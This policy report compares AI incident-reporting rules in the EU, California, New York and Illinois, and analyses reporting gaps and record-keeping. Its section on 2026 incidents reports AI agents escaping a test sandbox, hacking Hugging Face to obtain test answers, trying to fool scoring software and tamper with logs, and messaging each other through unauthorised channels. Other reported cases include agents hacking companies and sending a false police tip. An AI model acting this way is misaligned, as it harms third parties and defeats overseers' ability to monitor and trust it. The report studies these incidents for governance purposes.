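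All three states set a shorter deadline for emergencies. When an incident puts people in immediate danger of being killed or seriously hurt, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. That authority may be the police or a public safety agency, because the purpose is to reach someone who can intervene. In Illinois, the developer must still send the 72-hour report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

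These deadlines do not help if the developer does not notice the incident. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on incidents in generative AI cloud services, which found that people reported 38.3% of them and automated monitors detected the rest. A company with poor monitoring, or no easy way for users to complain, may learn of an incident late and still meet the reporting deadline.

| Regime | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline for first report | Confidentiality |
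|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems (Article 73) | Serious incident, defined mainly by harm that has occurred | National market surveillance authority, or the AI Office for systems it supervises | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | Authorities must protect trade secrets and other confidential information; no duty to publish reports |
| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk (Article 55 and the Code) | Serious incident; for signatories, also a serious cybersecurity breach such as theft of weights | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; for signatories, 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | As for high-risk systems |
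| California | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services; in an emergency, an appropriate authority | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Exempt from public records law |
| New York, from 2027 | Critical safety incident | New office in the Department of Financial Services; in an emergency, an appropriate authority | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Exempt from public records law |
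| Illinois, from 2027 | Critical safety incident | Emergency management agency and attorney general; in an emergency, an appropriate authority | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Exempt from public records law |

### Who can read the reports

Outsiders will see very little of what developers report. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that the laws in California and New York do not require public disclosure. In the EU, reports on high-risk systems and on general models go to different authorities, and no one is required to combine or publish them.

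Illinois officials may pass a report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security. From January 2029, the emergency management agency must also produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. California's agency has a similar duty from 2027. So few companies are large enough to train frontier models that a summary with useful detail might reveal which one it concerns, and officials may leave out the detail for that reason.

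Keeping incident reports secret is useful because a report on a theft may describe a security hole that the company has not yet closed, and companies may write more frankly if competitors and journalists cannot read their reports. But secrecy also stops other developers from learning about a fault that their own models may share, unless an official decides to warn them.

### Thieves steal a model's weights

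Suppose a developer discovers on Monday 1 February 2027 that thieves have copied the weights of its newest frontier model. The developer sells the model in the EU and all three states, and has signed the Code of Practice. The theft has hurt nobody so far.

Four weeks later, criminals use the stolen model to attack a hospital's computers, and a patient dies because doctors cannot open her records. On 1 March, investigators show the developer proof that the attackers used its model.

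| Regime | After the theft | After the death |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | No report, because the model is not itself a high-risk system | No report, for the same reason |
| EU, Code of Practice | Report by 6 February | Report by 11 March |
| California | No report | Report by 16 March |
| New York | No report | Report by 4 March |
| Illinois | No report | Report by 4 March |

If the attack is still endangering other patients, the developer must also alert an appropriate authority by 2 March under the state laws.

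Once somebody has died, New York and Illinois require a report sooner than the EU does. But in February, when a warning could still have helped hospitals prepare, the developer did not have to report to any American state. It might choose to call the FBI, and a listed company might have to tell investors about a theft that affects its value. The AI Office would know about the theft, but the Code does not require the Office to tell American officials.

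The states' rule also depends on facts that the developer may never learn. The developer can see that someone has copied its weights, but may not see what the thieves do with them on other people's computers. The hospital sees the harm but may not know which model the attackers used. Gomez and colleagues call this "detection asymmetry" and argue for requiring a report as soon as the developer can see the danger, especially when there is little time to act and the possible harm is severe and irreversible.

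New York's original bill required reports of the theft of model weights if the theft gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The state dropped that clause when it adopted California's definition, so the rules in all three states now omit one of the clearest warning signs.

If a model copies its own weights out of the company, the Code treats this like any other theft of weights. In the states, it could count as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt, provided the model deceived its developer to get past the controls and this showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. A model that escaped through a gap in security without deceiving anyone might not qualify.

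### Should developers have to report near misses?

Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI framework that requires near-miss reporting, but Sidhu and colleagues describe a proposal by Dixon and Frase for a mandatory scheme that would count near misses as incidents. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes explicit coverage of near misses among its criteria for a good reporting system. The AI Incident Database, a public collection built mostly from news stories, already accepts "near harm" events.

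Supporters of near-miss reporting can cite an incident at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that Gomez and colleagues class as a near miss. Security researchers got into an exposed database in less than three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, which let software act on behalf of an account. The researchers did little damage, but criminals with the same access could have done a great deal. If providers had to report only completed harm, a regulator would not be told of such a flaw until someone had used it to cause harm.

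Opponents worry about the volume of reports. Suppose a provider handles a billion conversations a day, and in one out of a million its model gives a dangerous answer that the user ignores. If each such answer counted as a near miss, the provider would file 1,000 reports a day, and an agency with a few dozen staff could not read them all. Companies would also need a workable definition of a near miss. Sidhu and colleagues list two open problems: where to draw the line between an incident and a near miss, and whether a repeated failure counts once or each time it occurs.

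Companies also fear incriminating themselves. According to act legal, the Commission has made clear that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This is only partly reassuring, because the AI Office, which receives the reports, also investigates breaches of the act and may open an investigation because of what a report contains. The problem is worse in Illinois, where the developer must report to the attorney general, the only official who can sue it under the state's act. Reports there are exempt from public records law, which keeps them from journalists, but the state's own lawyers can still see them. A duty to report near misses would increase companies' fear, because they would have to hand over evidence of mistakes that nobody outside would otherwise have discovered.

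International aviation rules separate learning from punishment by requiring investigators to examine serious near misses without assigning blame. An AI regulator could copy this by sending near-miss reports to a body that cannot impose fines. But a reckless company could use a report to avoid punishment, so the protection would need exceptions, for example for deliberate violations.

The objection about volume is strong against a duty to report every near miss, but weak against a short list of dangerous events. Gomez and colleagues propose three that would call for immediate action whether or not anyone is hurt: a model helping someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of weights, and loss of the developer's control. They borrow the idea from the World Health Organization's rules, which require a country to report even a single case of smallpox. Thefts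 of frontier weights should be rare enough for an agency to read every report. Help with weapons would need a tighter definition, or a developer might have to report every answer that contained some chemistry.

### Small harms that add up and harm that nobody can undo

Gomez and colleagues reached these conclusions by designing eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response and applying them to ten cases. Five cases warranted escalation, two warranted an alert to other countries, and three warranted neither. They tested their own criteria rather than the EU and Californian rules. Ten cases are too few to show how often a law would miss an incident, but they help show what kind of incident the existing rules overlook.

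Reporting rules can miss harms that are small individually but large in total. In one of the cases, users of the chatbot Grok created sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. On a five-point scale, a single image might score two or three, but millions together reach four or five. California's threshold for catastrophic harm applies to a single incident. The EU act recognises that harm can spread at scale but has no procedure for detecting this pattern. A provider could therefore assess each image separately and conclude that none needed to be reported.

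The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act already holds European banks to a stricter rule, requiring them to combine computer incidents that share a root cause when deciding whether to report. The same rule could work for AI when one faulty update causes many failures. It is harder to apply when the harm comes from ordinary use, because there is no single event to report. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for conditions such as psychosis and mania, but the estimate does not measure how many of these people the chatbot made worse.

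For such cases, Gomez and colleagues suggest setting a baseline and reporting unusual changes from it, as banks do with fraud losses. If the share of affected users rose from 0.07% to 0.14% after a new release, the provider would have to tell the regulator. Companies would first have to measure the same thing in the same way, because at present each chooses its own categories. A baseline set early could also make a high level of harm look normal.

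The other gap concerns irreversible harm. Gomez and colleagues treat irreversibility as a separate reason to escalate, and ask whether anyone can contain the damage, regain control, restore the technical systems and repair the effects on society. A theft of model weights can't be contained, for example, because the thieves can make unlimited copies. Neither the EU act nor the state laws make irreversibility a separate reason to escalate. In the EU's definition it narrows the duty to report, because a disruption of critical infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible. A power cut that affected millions of people for a day might therefore fall outside that category, although it could still count if it seriously harmed people or property.

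In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) surveyed jurisdictions including the EU but not the United States, and found the same three gaps, on near misses, accumulated harm and irreversibility. Many of the reporting duties they found came from older sector-specific laws, and so applied to businesses that use AI rather than to model developers.

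### The OECD's common framework

In 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, published a common framework for reporting AI incidents. It is meant as a non-binding benchmark for governments and companies in any country or sector. The European Commission says its rules for high-risk systems seek to align with the framework wherever possible.

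The OECD's definition of an incident, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, is broader than the EU's. It includes any injury to a person, whereas the EU requires serious harm, so a warehouse robot that bruises a worker would count as an incident only under the OECD's definition. The OECD also includes disruption of critical infrastructure even if it is not serious or irreversible. Its definition covers a "series of events" too, which can include small harms that accumulate. Like the EU, the OECD counts an event as an incident only if it causes actual harm. It classifies events that could lead to harm separately, as hazards.

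A shared format would let a developer reuse much of one report for several authorities and let researchers compare incidents across countries. Deadlines and legal triggers for reporting would still differ, so the developer whose weights were stolen would still have to report to the EU but not to California.

It also would not show whether AI was becoming more dangerous. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Schwab and colleagues. Mengesha and colleagues warn that such a rise can reflect more harm per use, more use, or more willingness to report. To tell these apart, regulators would also need to know how much people use each system, which incident reports do not usually include.

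## How did the reporting rules work in the incidents of 2026?

The rules did little to reveal the year's incidents. Most became known because a victim, a researcher or a journalist noticed them, or because the company chose to disclose them. In the most serious case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. California officials said their law did not require a report. OpenAI reported the attack to the EU's AI Office, although lawyers disagree about whether it had to. By early December, the European Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic but had not announced formal proceedings against either.

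### The attack on Hugging Face

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes an OpenAI test of how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. Researchers switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. Instead of solving the test's tasks, the agents used a previously unknown software flaw to get online and then broke into Hugging Face to obtain the answers, apparently without any human telling them to.

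OpenAI may have had a warning in May, when its staff noticed unusual communications during testing but let the training run continue, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Duty behind it |
|---|---|---|
| May | OpenAI staff notice unusual communications during testing | No duty to tell anyone outside |
| 7–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | |
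| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an autonomous agent has breached its systems | AI laws put no duty on the victim |
| 21 July | OpenAI says the agents were its own | None to tell the public |
| By late August | OpenAI notifies the AI Office | Article 55 of the EU AI Act, though lawyers dispute whether it applied |
| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first requests for information to AI providers | Enforcement powers in force since 2 August |
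| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish their reports | None; OpenAI agreed to the investigation |
| October | The Commission asks OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents | The same enforcement powers |
| 16 November | California's attorney general sues OpenAI | General business and nuisance law |

For the outside investigation, two employees of METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to the copy of their report in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The investigators found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, as Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported. Until then, people had believed that one or two agents carried out the attack. About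 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised.

Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, adds in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring software into accepting their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

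The investigators concentrated on 7 to 13 July, the period that OpenAI had defined as the incident, so the investigation is weaker evidence about what staff knew in May. They stated that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. No law required any of this work. If OpenAI had refused, the public might still think that one or two agents were involved.

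### Did California require a report?

Only California's law was in force in July, but New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident the same way, so the answer would probably be the same under their laws for a similar attack in 2027.

The attack injured nobody and caused far less than a billion dollars of damage, so it could qualify only under the clause on models that deceive their developers. The clause requires deception to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke it, and a materially increased catastrophic risk.

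In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the attack might meet each of these conditions but doubted that it met all of them. The agents had tried to pass the test with stolen answers, which looked deceptive, but they may just have been using every available means. Nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whether they had tried to hide what they did. The test measured hacking ability, so it was arguably not designed to provoke deception. The increase in catastrophic risk was the hardest condition to meet, because almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the possible damage, and this attack did not come close to causing mass casualties.

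The August findings strengthen the case for a report. An agent that tampers with logs is trying to deceive whoever reads them. Hundreds of agents also attacked a real company for days without instructions, which resembles one of the dangers the law names, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Even so, an official could reasonably decide that an attack to get test answers does not show a greater risk of catastrophe as the law defines it. California officials said in September that the incident fell below the threshold, according to GovAI's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

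OpenAI knew by 21 July that its agents were responsible, so California's 15-day deadline would have passed by 5 August. The evidence about the logs came out three weeks after that. The rule is flawed because a developer has to decide whether it owes a report before anyone has done the investigation that would settle the question. Arnold and Llerena similarly argue that reports should not depend on having this information first, since they are supposed to produce it.

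California might not have learned much from a report anyway. State laws require little more than the date and a brief summary, which OpenAI had already given the public. Arnold and Llerena list questions that a useful report would answer, including how hard the sandbox was to escape, how the company detected the breach, how long detection took, and whether the company had seen similar incidents before. The last question would have covered the unusual communications in May.

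California's lawsuit of 16 November relies on older, general laws, so it does not depend on whether OpenAI was required to file a report. Federal hacking law looks less promising, because prosecutors must prove that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, argue that it is hard to identify who is responsible when an AI system acts by itself.

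### Did the EU require a report?

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by legal scholars Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026), concludes that OpenAI had to report the attack under the EU AI Act, but that future incidents may not have to be reported. Fischer and Presta are less certain that OpenAI had to report the attack, because it arguably caused none of the harms in the act's definition of a serious incident.

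Serious harm to property is probably the best argument for a duty to report. Hugging Face bore costs, and the act does not say how large a loss must be to count as serious. DLA Piper (2025) notes that many terms in the definition are undefined or vague. A breach of data protection law could also qualify if the agents reached personal data, because that law protects a fundamental right.

The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. An attack by hundreds of agents on another company fits that category better than anything in the act. But the Code applies only to signatories, and according to Fischer and Presta, the Commission's guidance that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches is not binding.

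### The exemption for research and testing

OpenAI could also argue that the act did not apply to these models at all. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development of AI models before they are placed on the market, meaning first supplied in the EU. The definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. Huxiu explains that the safety duties, including incident reporting, therefore depend on the provider placing a model on the market.

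The exemption has a sensible purpose. A laboratory may build dozens of experimental models that it never releases, and treating each as a product would slow research without protecting any customer. The exemption also seems to apply to the July attack, since OpenAI's technical report describes the model that primarily drove the incident as an internal research prototype "not intended for release".

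However, Arnold and Llerena say that the attack also involved agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI was already supplying that model in the EU, testing it no longer counted as research before release, and OpenAI had the usual duties for it. On this reading, an attack by a prototype may be reportable only if a released model was also involved. That would be consistent with both parts of Bastians and Herbosch's conclusion.

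Article 2 also says that the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. This is a weak argument for a duty to report, even though the agents reached the real world. The act uses that phrase for a planned, temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, which does not describe an escape.

Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the act may cover models that a company never releases publicly. This reading has some support in one of the act's recitals, which help courts interpret it. Under that recital, the duties should not apply to a model used purely internally if that use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. A company might not meet those conditions if it relies on an unreleased model to run its public services, or if the model exposes personal data.

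The Commission may also be able to avoid the question of reporting. People familiar with its plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Lawyers doubt that the act reaches that far (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

If the exemption does apply, it leaves out some of the models that most need watching. Developers often use their most capable models internally first, and may remove safeguards to test what those models can do. GovAI recommends that reporting rules cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. To avoid making laboratories report every failed experiment, lawmakers could require a report only when a model under test gets out of its test environment or affects someone outside the company.

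### Incidents that took longer to come out

The attack on Hugging Face became public within days. Other incidents took months.

In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it to pass messages to one another. They wrote about 18,000 posts in two months, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Outside researchers found the posts, and OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September. Reuters established that the company's leaders had known for weeks.

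The wiki incident is hard to fit into the EU's definition because the agents stole nothing and nobody has shown any measurable harm. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, suggests that a company promising to disclose more could hardly insist on reading the rules narrowly. Hennis, whose firm sells compliance advice, also points out that the Code lists public forums among the places a provider may monitor for misuse of its models. Monitoring them might have found the wiki earlier, but the Code does not require it.

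It is unclear whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident to the EU. TNW, citing Reuters, wrote that a Commission spokesperson had confirmed receiving a report but would not say when OpenAI sent it. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, said that OpenAI had not reported it. Both accounts appear to be based on the same spokesperson's remarks. Even if OpenAI did send a report, the public cannot judge whether it did so "without undue delay", as the act requires, because the date has not been disclosed.

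Euractiv reported mainly on another incident, at RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. On 11 September, independent researchers said that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the rest. The Commission said OpenAI had not filed a formal report. OpenAI probably did not have to file one if its account is correct.

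Fischer and Presta describe two more delays. OpenAI discovered that an agent had breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but waited a month to tell the government, and then emailed a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test run by an outside laboratory, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Google said the model had guessed login details that it believed were within the scope of the test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

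In the summer, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October, it described further unintended actions on real websites. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how a model meant to complete a practice version of a US government form found the real one when the practice page failed to load. In May and August, it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department, which processed none of them. Anthropic itself reported this to the government. Another model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders in July. The police site marked the tip as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", Fortune reported in October.

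| Incident | Who brought it to light | Delay | Formal report under an AI law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | The victim, then OpenAI | Days | Yes, to the AI Office |
| German wiki (OpenAI) | Outside researchers | Months | Yes according to TNW, no according to Euractiv |
| RubyGems (OpenAI) | Outside researchers | About four months | None by 18 September |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | OpenAI | A month from discovery to telling the government | None known |
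| Three companies (Google) | Google, when a newspaper asked | Nearly two months | None known |
| Visa applications (Anthropic) | Anthropic | Up to five months before the public knew | None known; Anthropic told the US government |
| False police tip (Anthropic) | Anthropic | About two months | None known |

### Discovery and delay

Victims are most likely to notice an attack when they have security staff and the attack is disruptive. Hugging Face met both conditions, but nobody was watching the dormant wiki, and the police had no reason to think a piece of spam came from an AI model. Even Hugging Face could tell only that an autonomous agent had attacked it, and the public waited five days to learn whose agent it was. GovAI recommends more reliable ways to trace agents to their developers, which would let victims contact the right company.

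GovAI also notes that the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent research and through disclosures by AI companies, hacked companies and government evaluators. It sees this as a sign of important gaps in the reporting rules. But the rules keep reports confidential, so the public would seldom hear of an incident from an official report even if every developer complied. A better test is whether regulators learned of incidents before outsiders exposed them. Regulators had no formal report on RubyGems, and the other OpenAI cases can't be checked because the dates are secret.

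Some of the delay came from companies wanting to finish their own investigations first. OpenAI gave that explanation when it apologised to Australia, and admitted it should have shared its early findings sooner. Arnold and Llerena suggest that when a full report would get in the way of containing the damage, the developer should send a simple notice at once and a detailed report once the incident is over. An early notice would have helped the Australian government, but neither the EU act nor the state laws require a developer to notify an organisation its model has broken into.

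Companies can also benefit from staying silent, since Arnold and Llerena warn that those that volunteer information face more scrutiny than those that do not. OpenAI and Anthropic both published long accounts of their incidents, and both now face questions from the Commission. GovAI proposes trying out safe harbours for developers that report early and candidly.

In response to Anthropic's October disclosure, the US government's AI task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, although no federal law clearly requires this. It then asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a process for reporting incidents to federal officials, according to Hoefer. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents.

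### The AI Office's questions

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their safety duties, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described the questions to Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Office asked how developers stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen did not name the recipients. Separately, the Office asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

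Companies must answer such requests. A company that ignores the first request can expect a second, and then a fine if it ignores that too. According to TNW, a company can also be fined for an incomplete answer.

The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents followed in October. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but according to Constantin, the AI Office reportedly judged the documents insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was asking how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. The Commission had to ask for the number of incidents because it had not received it under the reporting rules.

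Neither the questions nor the answers are fully public, and the Commission has announced no findings. Stanciuc relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission is preparing formal investigations into both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

The agents attacked Hugging Face in the second week of July, but the Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until 2 August. OpenAI could argue that the Commission has no power to punish what happened before that date. The companies answered the October requests after the power to fine took effect, so the Commission may find it easier to fine a company for an incomplete answer about an attack than for the attack itself.

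## What records of detection and repair must a provider keep?

No single law lists every record a provider must keep. From December 2027, the EU AI Act will require automatic logs and continuous monitoring for high-risk systems. Companies that have signed the Code of Practice must already document nine kinds of information about each serious incident and keep the records for five years. California, New York and Illinois require little more than a date and a short description of the incident. None of these rules specifies how a provider must prove that a repair worked.

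### Logs and monitoring

Under Article 12 of the AI Act, a high-risk system must be able to automatically record events in a log throughout its lifetime, so that the provider can spot risks and the deployer can supervise the system. The act specifies what the log must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result.

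Other providers have to decide for themselves what to record. AESIA's *Records guide* (2025), non-binding advice from Spain's AI supervisory agency, suggests including the input, the output, the time, the user, and the model's version and settings. For a smart insulin pump, it adds the size of each dose and the patient's blood glucose before and after. Without a record of the version, a provider that updates its model often may be unable to reproduce a fault.

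Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data after sale, following a written plan. According to the law firm CMS, the purpose is to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. AESIA's *Post market monitoring guideline* gives the example of an insulin pump whose software normally makes about 45 predictions a minute and suddenly makes 3,640. An automatic alert goes to the supervisors, who examine the logs. A slow decline is harder to catch because each result can be acceptable on its own. If accuracy falls from 99.8% to 99.6% and then 99.2%, no single test breaches a 98% minimum, so the provider needs a history of results to see the trend.

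The rules for general-purpose models are looser. Signatories of the Code must carry out "appropriate" monitoring, but logging is only one of 11 example methods. The Code sets no minimum period for keeping chatbot conversations, so a company could delete them after a week without breaking a specific rule.

### From a signal to a case

A signal is anything that suggests a system may have caused harm. Many signals come from the provider's own software. Sidhu and colleagues describe fast filters that screen inputs and outputs, slower classifiers that re-examine flagged conversations, and periodic reviews that look for patterns in combined logs. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires signatories to invite reports from users and to check outside sources, including police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases.

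These outside signals matter because automated monitoring misses many incidents. In the 2025 study of generative AI cloud services by Yan and colleagues, it missed 38.3% of incidents, which people had to report instead. That figure leaves out incidents that nobody noticed. It also comes from faults in running cloud services, and software can recognise an outage more easily than a fluent but wrong answer about a drug. For harmful answers, the share that only a person would notice may well be higher.

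Many developers say little about how outsiders can reach them. Sidhu and colleagues compared the published safety frameworks of 11 developers and found that six explicitly described a channel for reports. The other five may have channels that their frameworks do not mention.

Someone then has to sort the signals, a step called triage. Neither the act nor the Code specifies who should do this or provides a severity scale. In AESIA's examples, alerts go to the team responsible for the system, and that team reports incidents to managers named in the monitoring plan. The legal reporting deadlines can serve as a rough severity scale, since they depend on the type of harm.

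The person on duty has to judge how bad the harm is and whether the system contributed to it. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) addresses both questions, but only for high-risk systems. It lists any condition that puts someone in hospital as an example of serious harm to health. It counts a malfunction as a cause if the harm would probably not have happened without it, even when a doctor or another person made the final decision.

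Too many alerts can overwhelm the people who check them. Sidhu and colleagues recommend merging duplicates and filtering out noise, but never suppressing severe alerts or new types of anomaly. The provider should also record why it dismissed a signal, because complaints that look trivial separately may form a pattern. In May 2026, OpenAI's staff let training continue despite the unusual communications. A dated note of their reasons would have helped later investigators establish what the staff knew.

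### What goes into the report

The Commission's template for general-purpose models covers nine items. The first seven belong in the initial report, and the other two can follow later.

| Field | What the provider enters | When |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Start and end of the incident, or best estimates | First report |
| Harm | What happened, and to which person or group | First report |
| Chain of events | The steps that led to the harm, directly or indirectly | First report |
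| Model | Which model was involved | First report |
| Evidence | A description of the material that shows the model's involvement | First report |
| Response | What the provider has done or intends to do, if anything | First report |
| Recommendations | What the authorities should do, if anything | First report |
| Root cause | The outputs that led to the harm, the inputs behind them, and any safeguards that failed | May follow; required in the final report |
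| Patterns | Related findings from monitoring, including data on near misses | May follow; required in the final report |

If a provider does not yet have a piece of information, it must record that the information is missing. The last field lets information about near misses reach the AI Office, but only after a related serious incident.

Some details of the template could confuse whoever fills it in. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the "end date" could mean the day the provider repaired the system or the day people stopped being harmed. They suggest marking each date as known, estimated or unknown. According to act legal, the template also has no clear field to show whether a report is the first, an update or the final one. A careful provider can add a case number, the type of report and both end dates.

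California's form is much shorter. A developer must state the date, why the event counts as a critical safety incident, and whether it involved internal use of a model, and must include a "short and plain statement" of what happened. The New York and Illinois requirements are similar. A developer could therefore comply without explaining the cause or saying whether it has fixed the fault. A short form is quick to complete in an emergency, but the EU also allows for this by asking for a brief first report and the details later.

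### Repair and proof of repair

After reporting a serious incident with a high-risk system, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Under Article 20 of the act, a provider with reason to think that its system breaks the rules must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and tell distributors and deployers, even if no incident has occurred. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also tell the authorities. The Code's commitment on incidents is narrower because it covers reports to authorities but not warnings to customers or users.

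An urgent repair can destroy evidence. AESIA's *Serious incident guideline* (2025) explains that, under Article 73, a provider investigating an incident must tell the authorities before altering a high-risk system in a way that could hinder later study of the causes. The Commission's draft guidance lists software updates, overwritten training data, disabled monitoring tools and edited logs as changes to consider. Patients may need protection within hours, but with software the provider can usually save an exact copy of the model, its settings and its logs, notify the authority, and then make the change.

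Root-cause analysis works backwards from the harm. In one method, fault-tree analysis, the investigator lists everything that had to go wrong. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose, for example, the list might include the model's wrong answer, a filter that failed to block it, pre-release tests that missed the fault, and the lack of a warning to check with a pharmacist. Each failure needs a different repair, so a provider that corrects only the wrong answer leaves the weak filter and the incomplete tests in place.

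The Code treats an incident as resolved once the provider has adopted measures to rectify the harm, where possible, and to assess and mitigate the related risks. But adopting a measure does not show that it works. Some of Waymo's cars, for example, illegally passed stopped school buses even after the company had installed software to prevent it. AESIA's non-binding records guide advises providers to compare data from before and after a repair.

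The number of tests also matters. A model that gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 times would pass 50 tests in a row about 95% of the time, even if the provider had repaired nothing. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, the provider needs about 3,000 tests in a row without a dangerous answer. This calculation assumes that the test questions resemble what people ask, so the file should include the questions as well as the score.

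### How long to keep each record

| Record | Minimum period | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic logs of a high-risk system | Six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it | EU AI Act, Article 19 for providers and Article 26 for deployers |
| Technical documentation of a high-risk system | Ten years after the system goes on the market | EU AI Act, Article 18 |
| Documentation of a general-purpose model | Ten years after the model goes on the market | Code of Practice, transparency chapter |
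| Descriptions of a systemic-risk model's design, evaluations and safeguards | Ten years after the model goes on the market | Code of Practice, safety chapter |
| Records of serious incidents with a systemic-risk model | Five years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later | Code of Practice, safety chapter |
| Unredacted audit report | As long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years | Illinois SB 315 |

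The Code's periods apply only to companies that have signed it. Its transparency chapter also requires signatories to save every earlier version of the model's documentation (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, *Global AI Governance Overview*, 2026).

Raw logs have the shortest retention period, although they are often the best evidence. Suppose a recruitment tool rejects a woman in January, and she learns in September that it ranked women lower. The provider may have deleted the log of her application in July. An authority could argue that a hiring tool's purpose requires a longer period, but the act specifies no period longer than six months. Providers therefore need to suspend routine deletion as soon as a credible complaint arrives. AESIA advises them to authorise and document every deletion, and to keep any records involved in legal proceedings.

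### A file from first complaint to verified repair

Suppose a company that has signed the Code runs a general chatbot in the EU on its own model, which has systemic risk. The chatbot makes a dangerous mistake about methotrexate, an arthritis drug that patients take once a week and that can kill them if taken daily. The company does not sell the chatbot as a medical device. If it did, injury reports would mostly fall under the EU's medical device rules.

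| Time in 2027 | Event | What goes in the file |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March, 09:12 | A woman complains that the chatbot told her father to take methotrexate every day; he is in hospital | The complaint; the conversation, with the model's version and settings |
| 1 March, 09:40 | The safety officer on duty gives the case the highest severity and suspends deletion of related logs | A signed note with the reasons |
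| 1 March, 11:05 | Engineers ask the same question 50 times and get the dangerous answer seven times | Test results; the deadline for the first report, 16 March |
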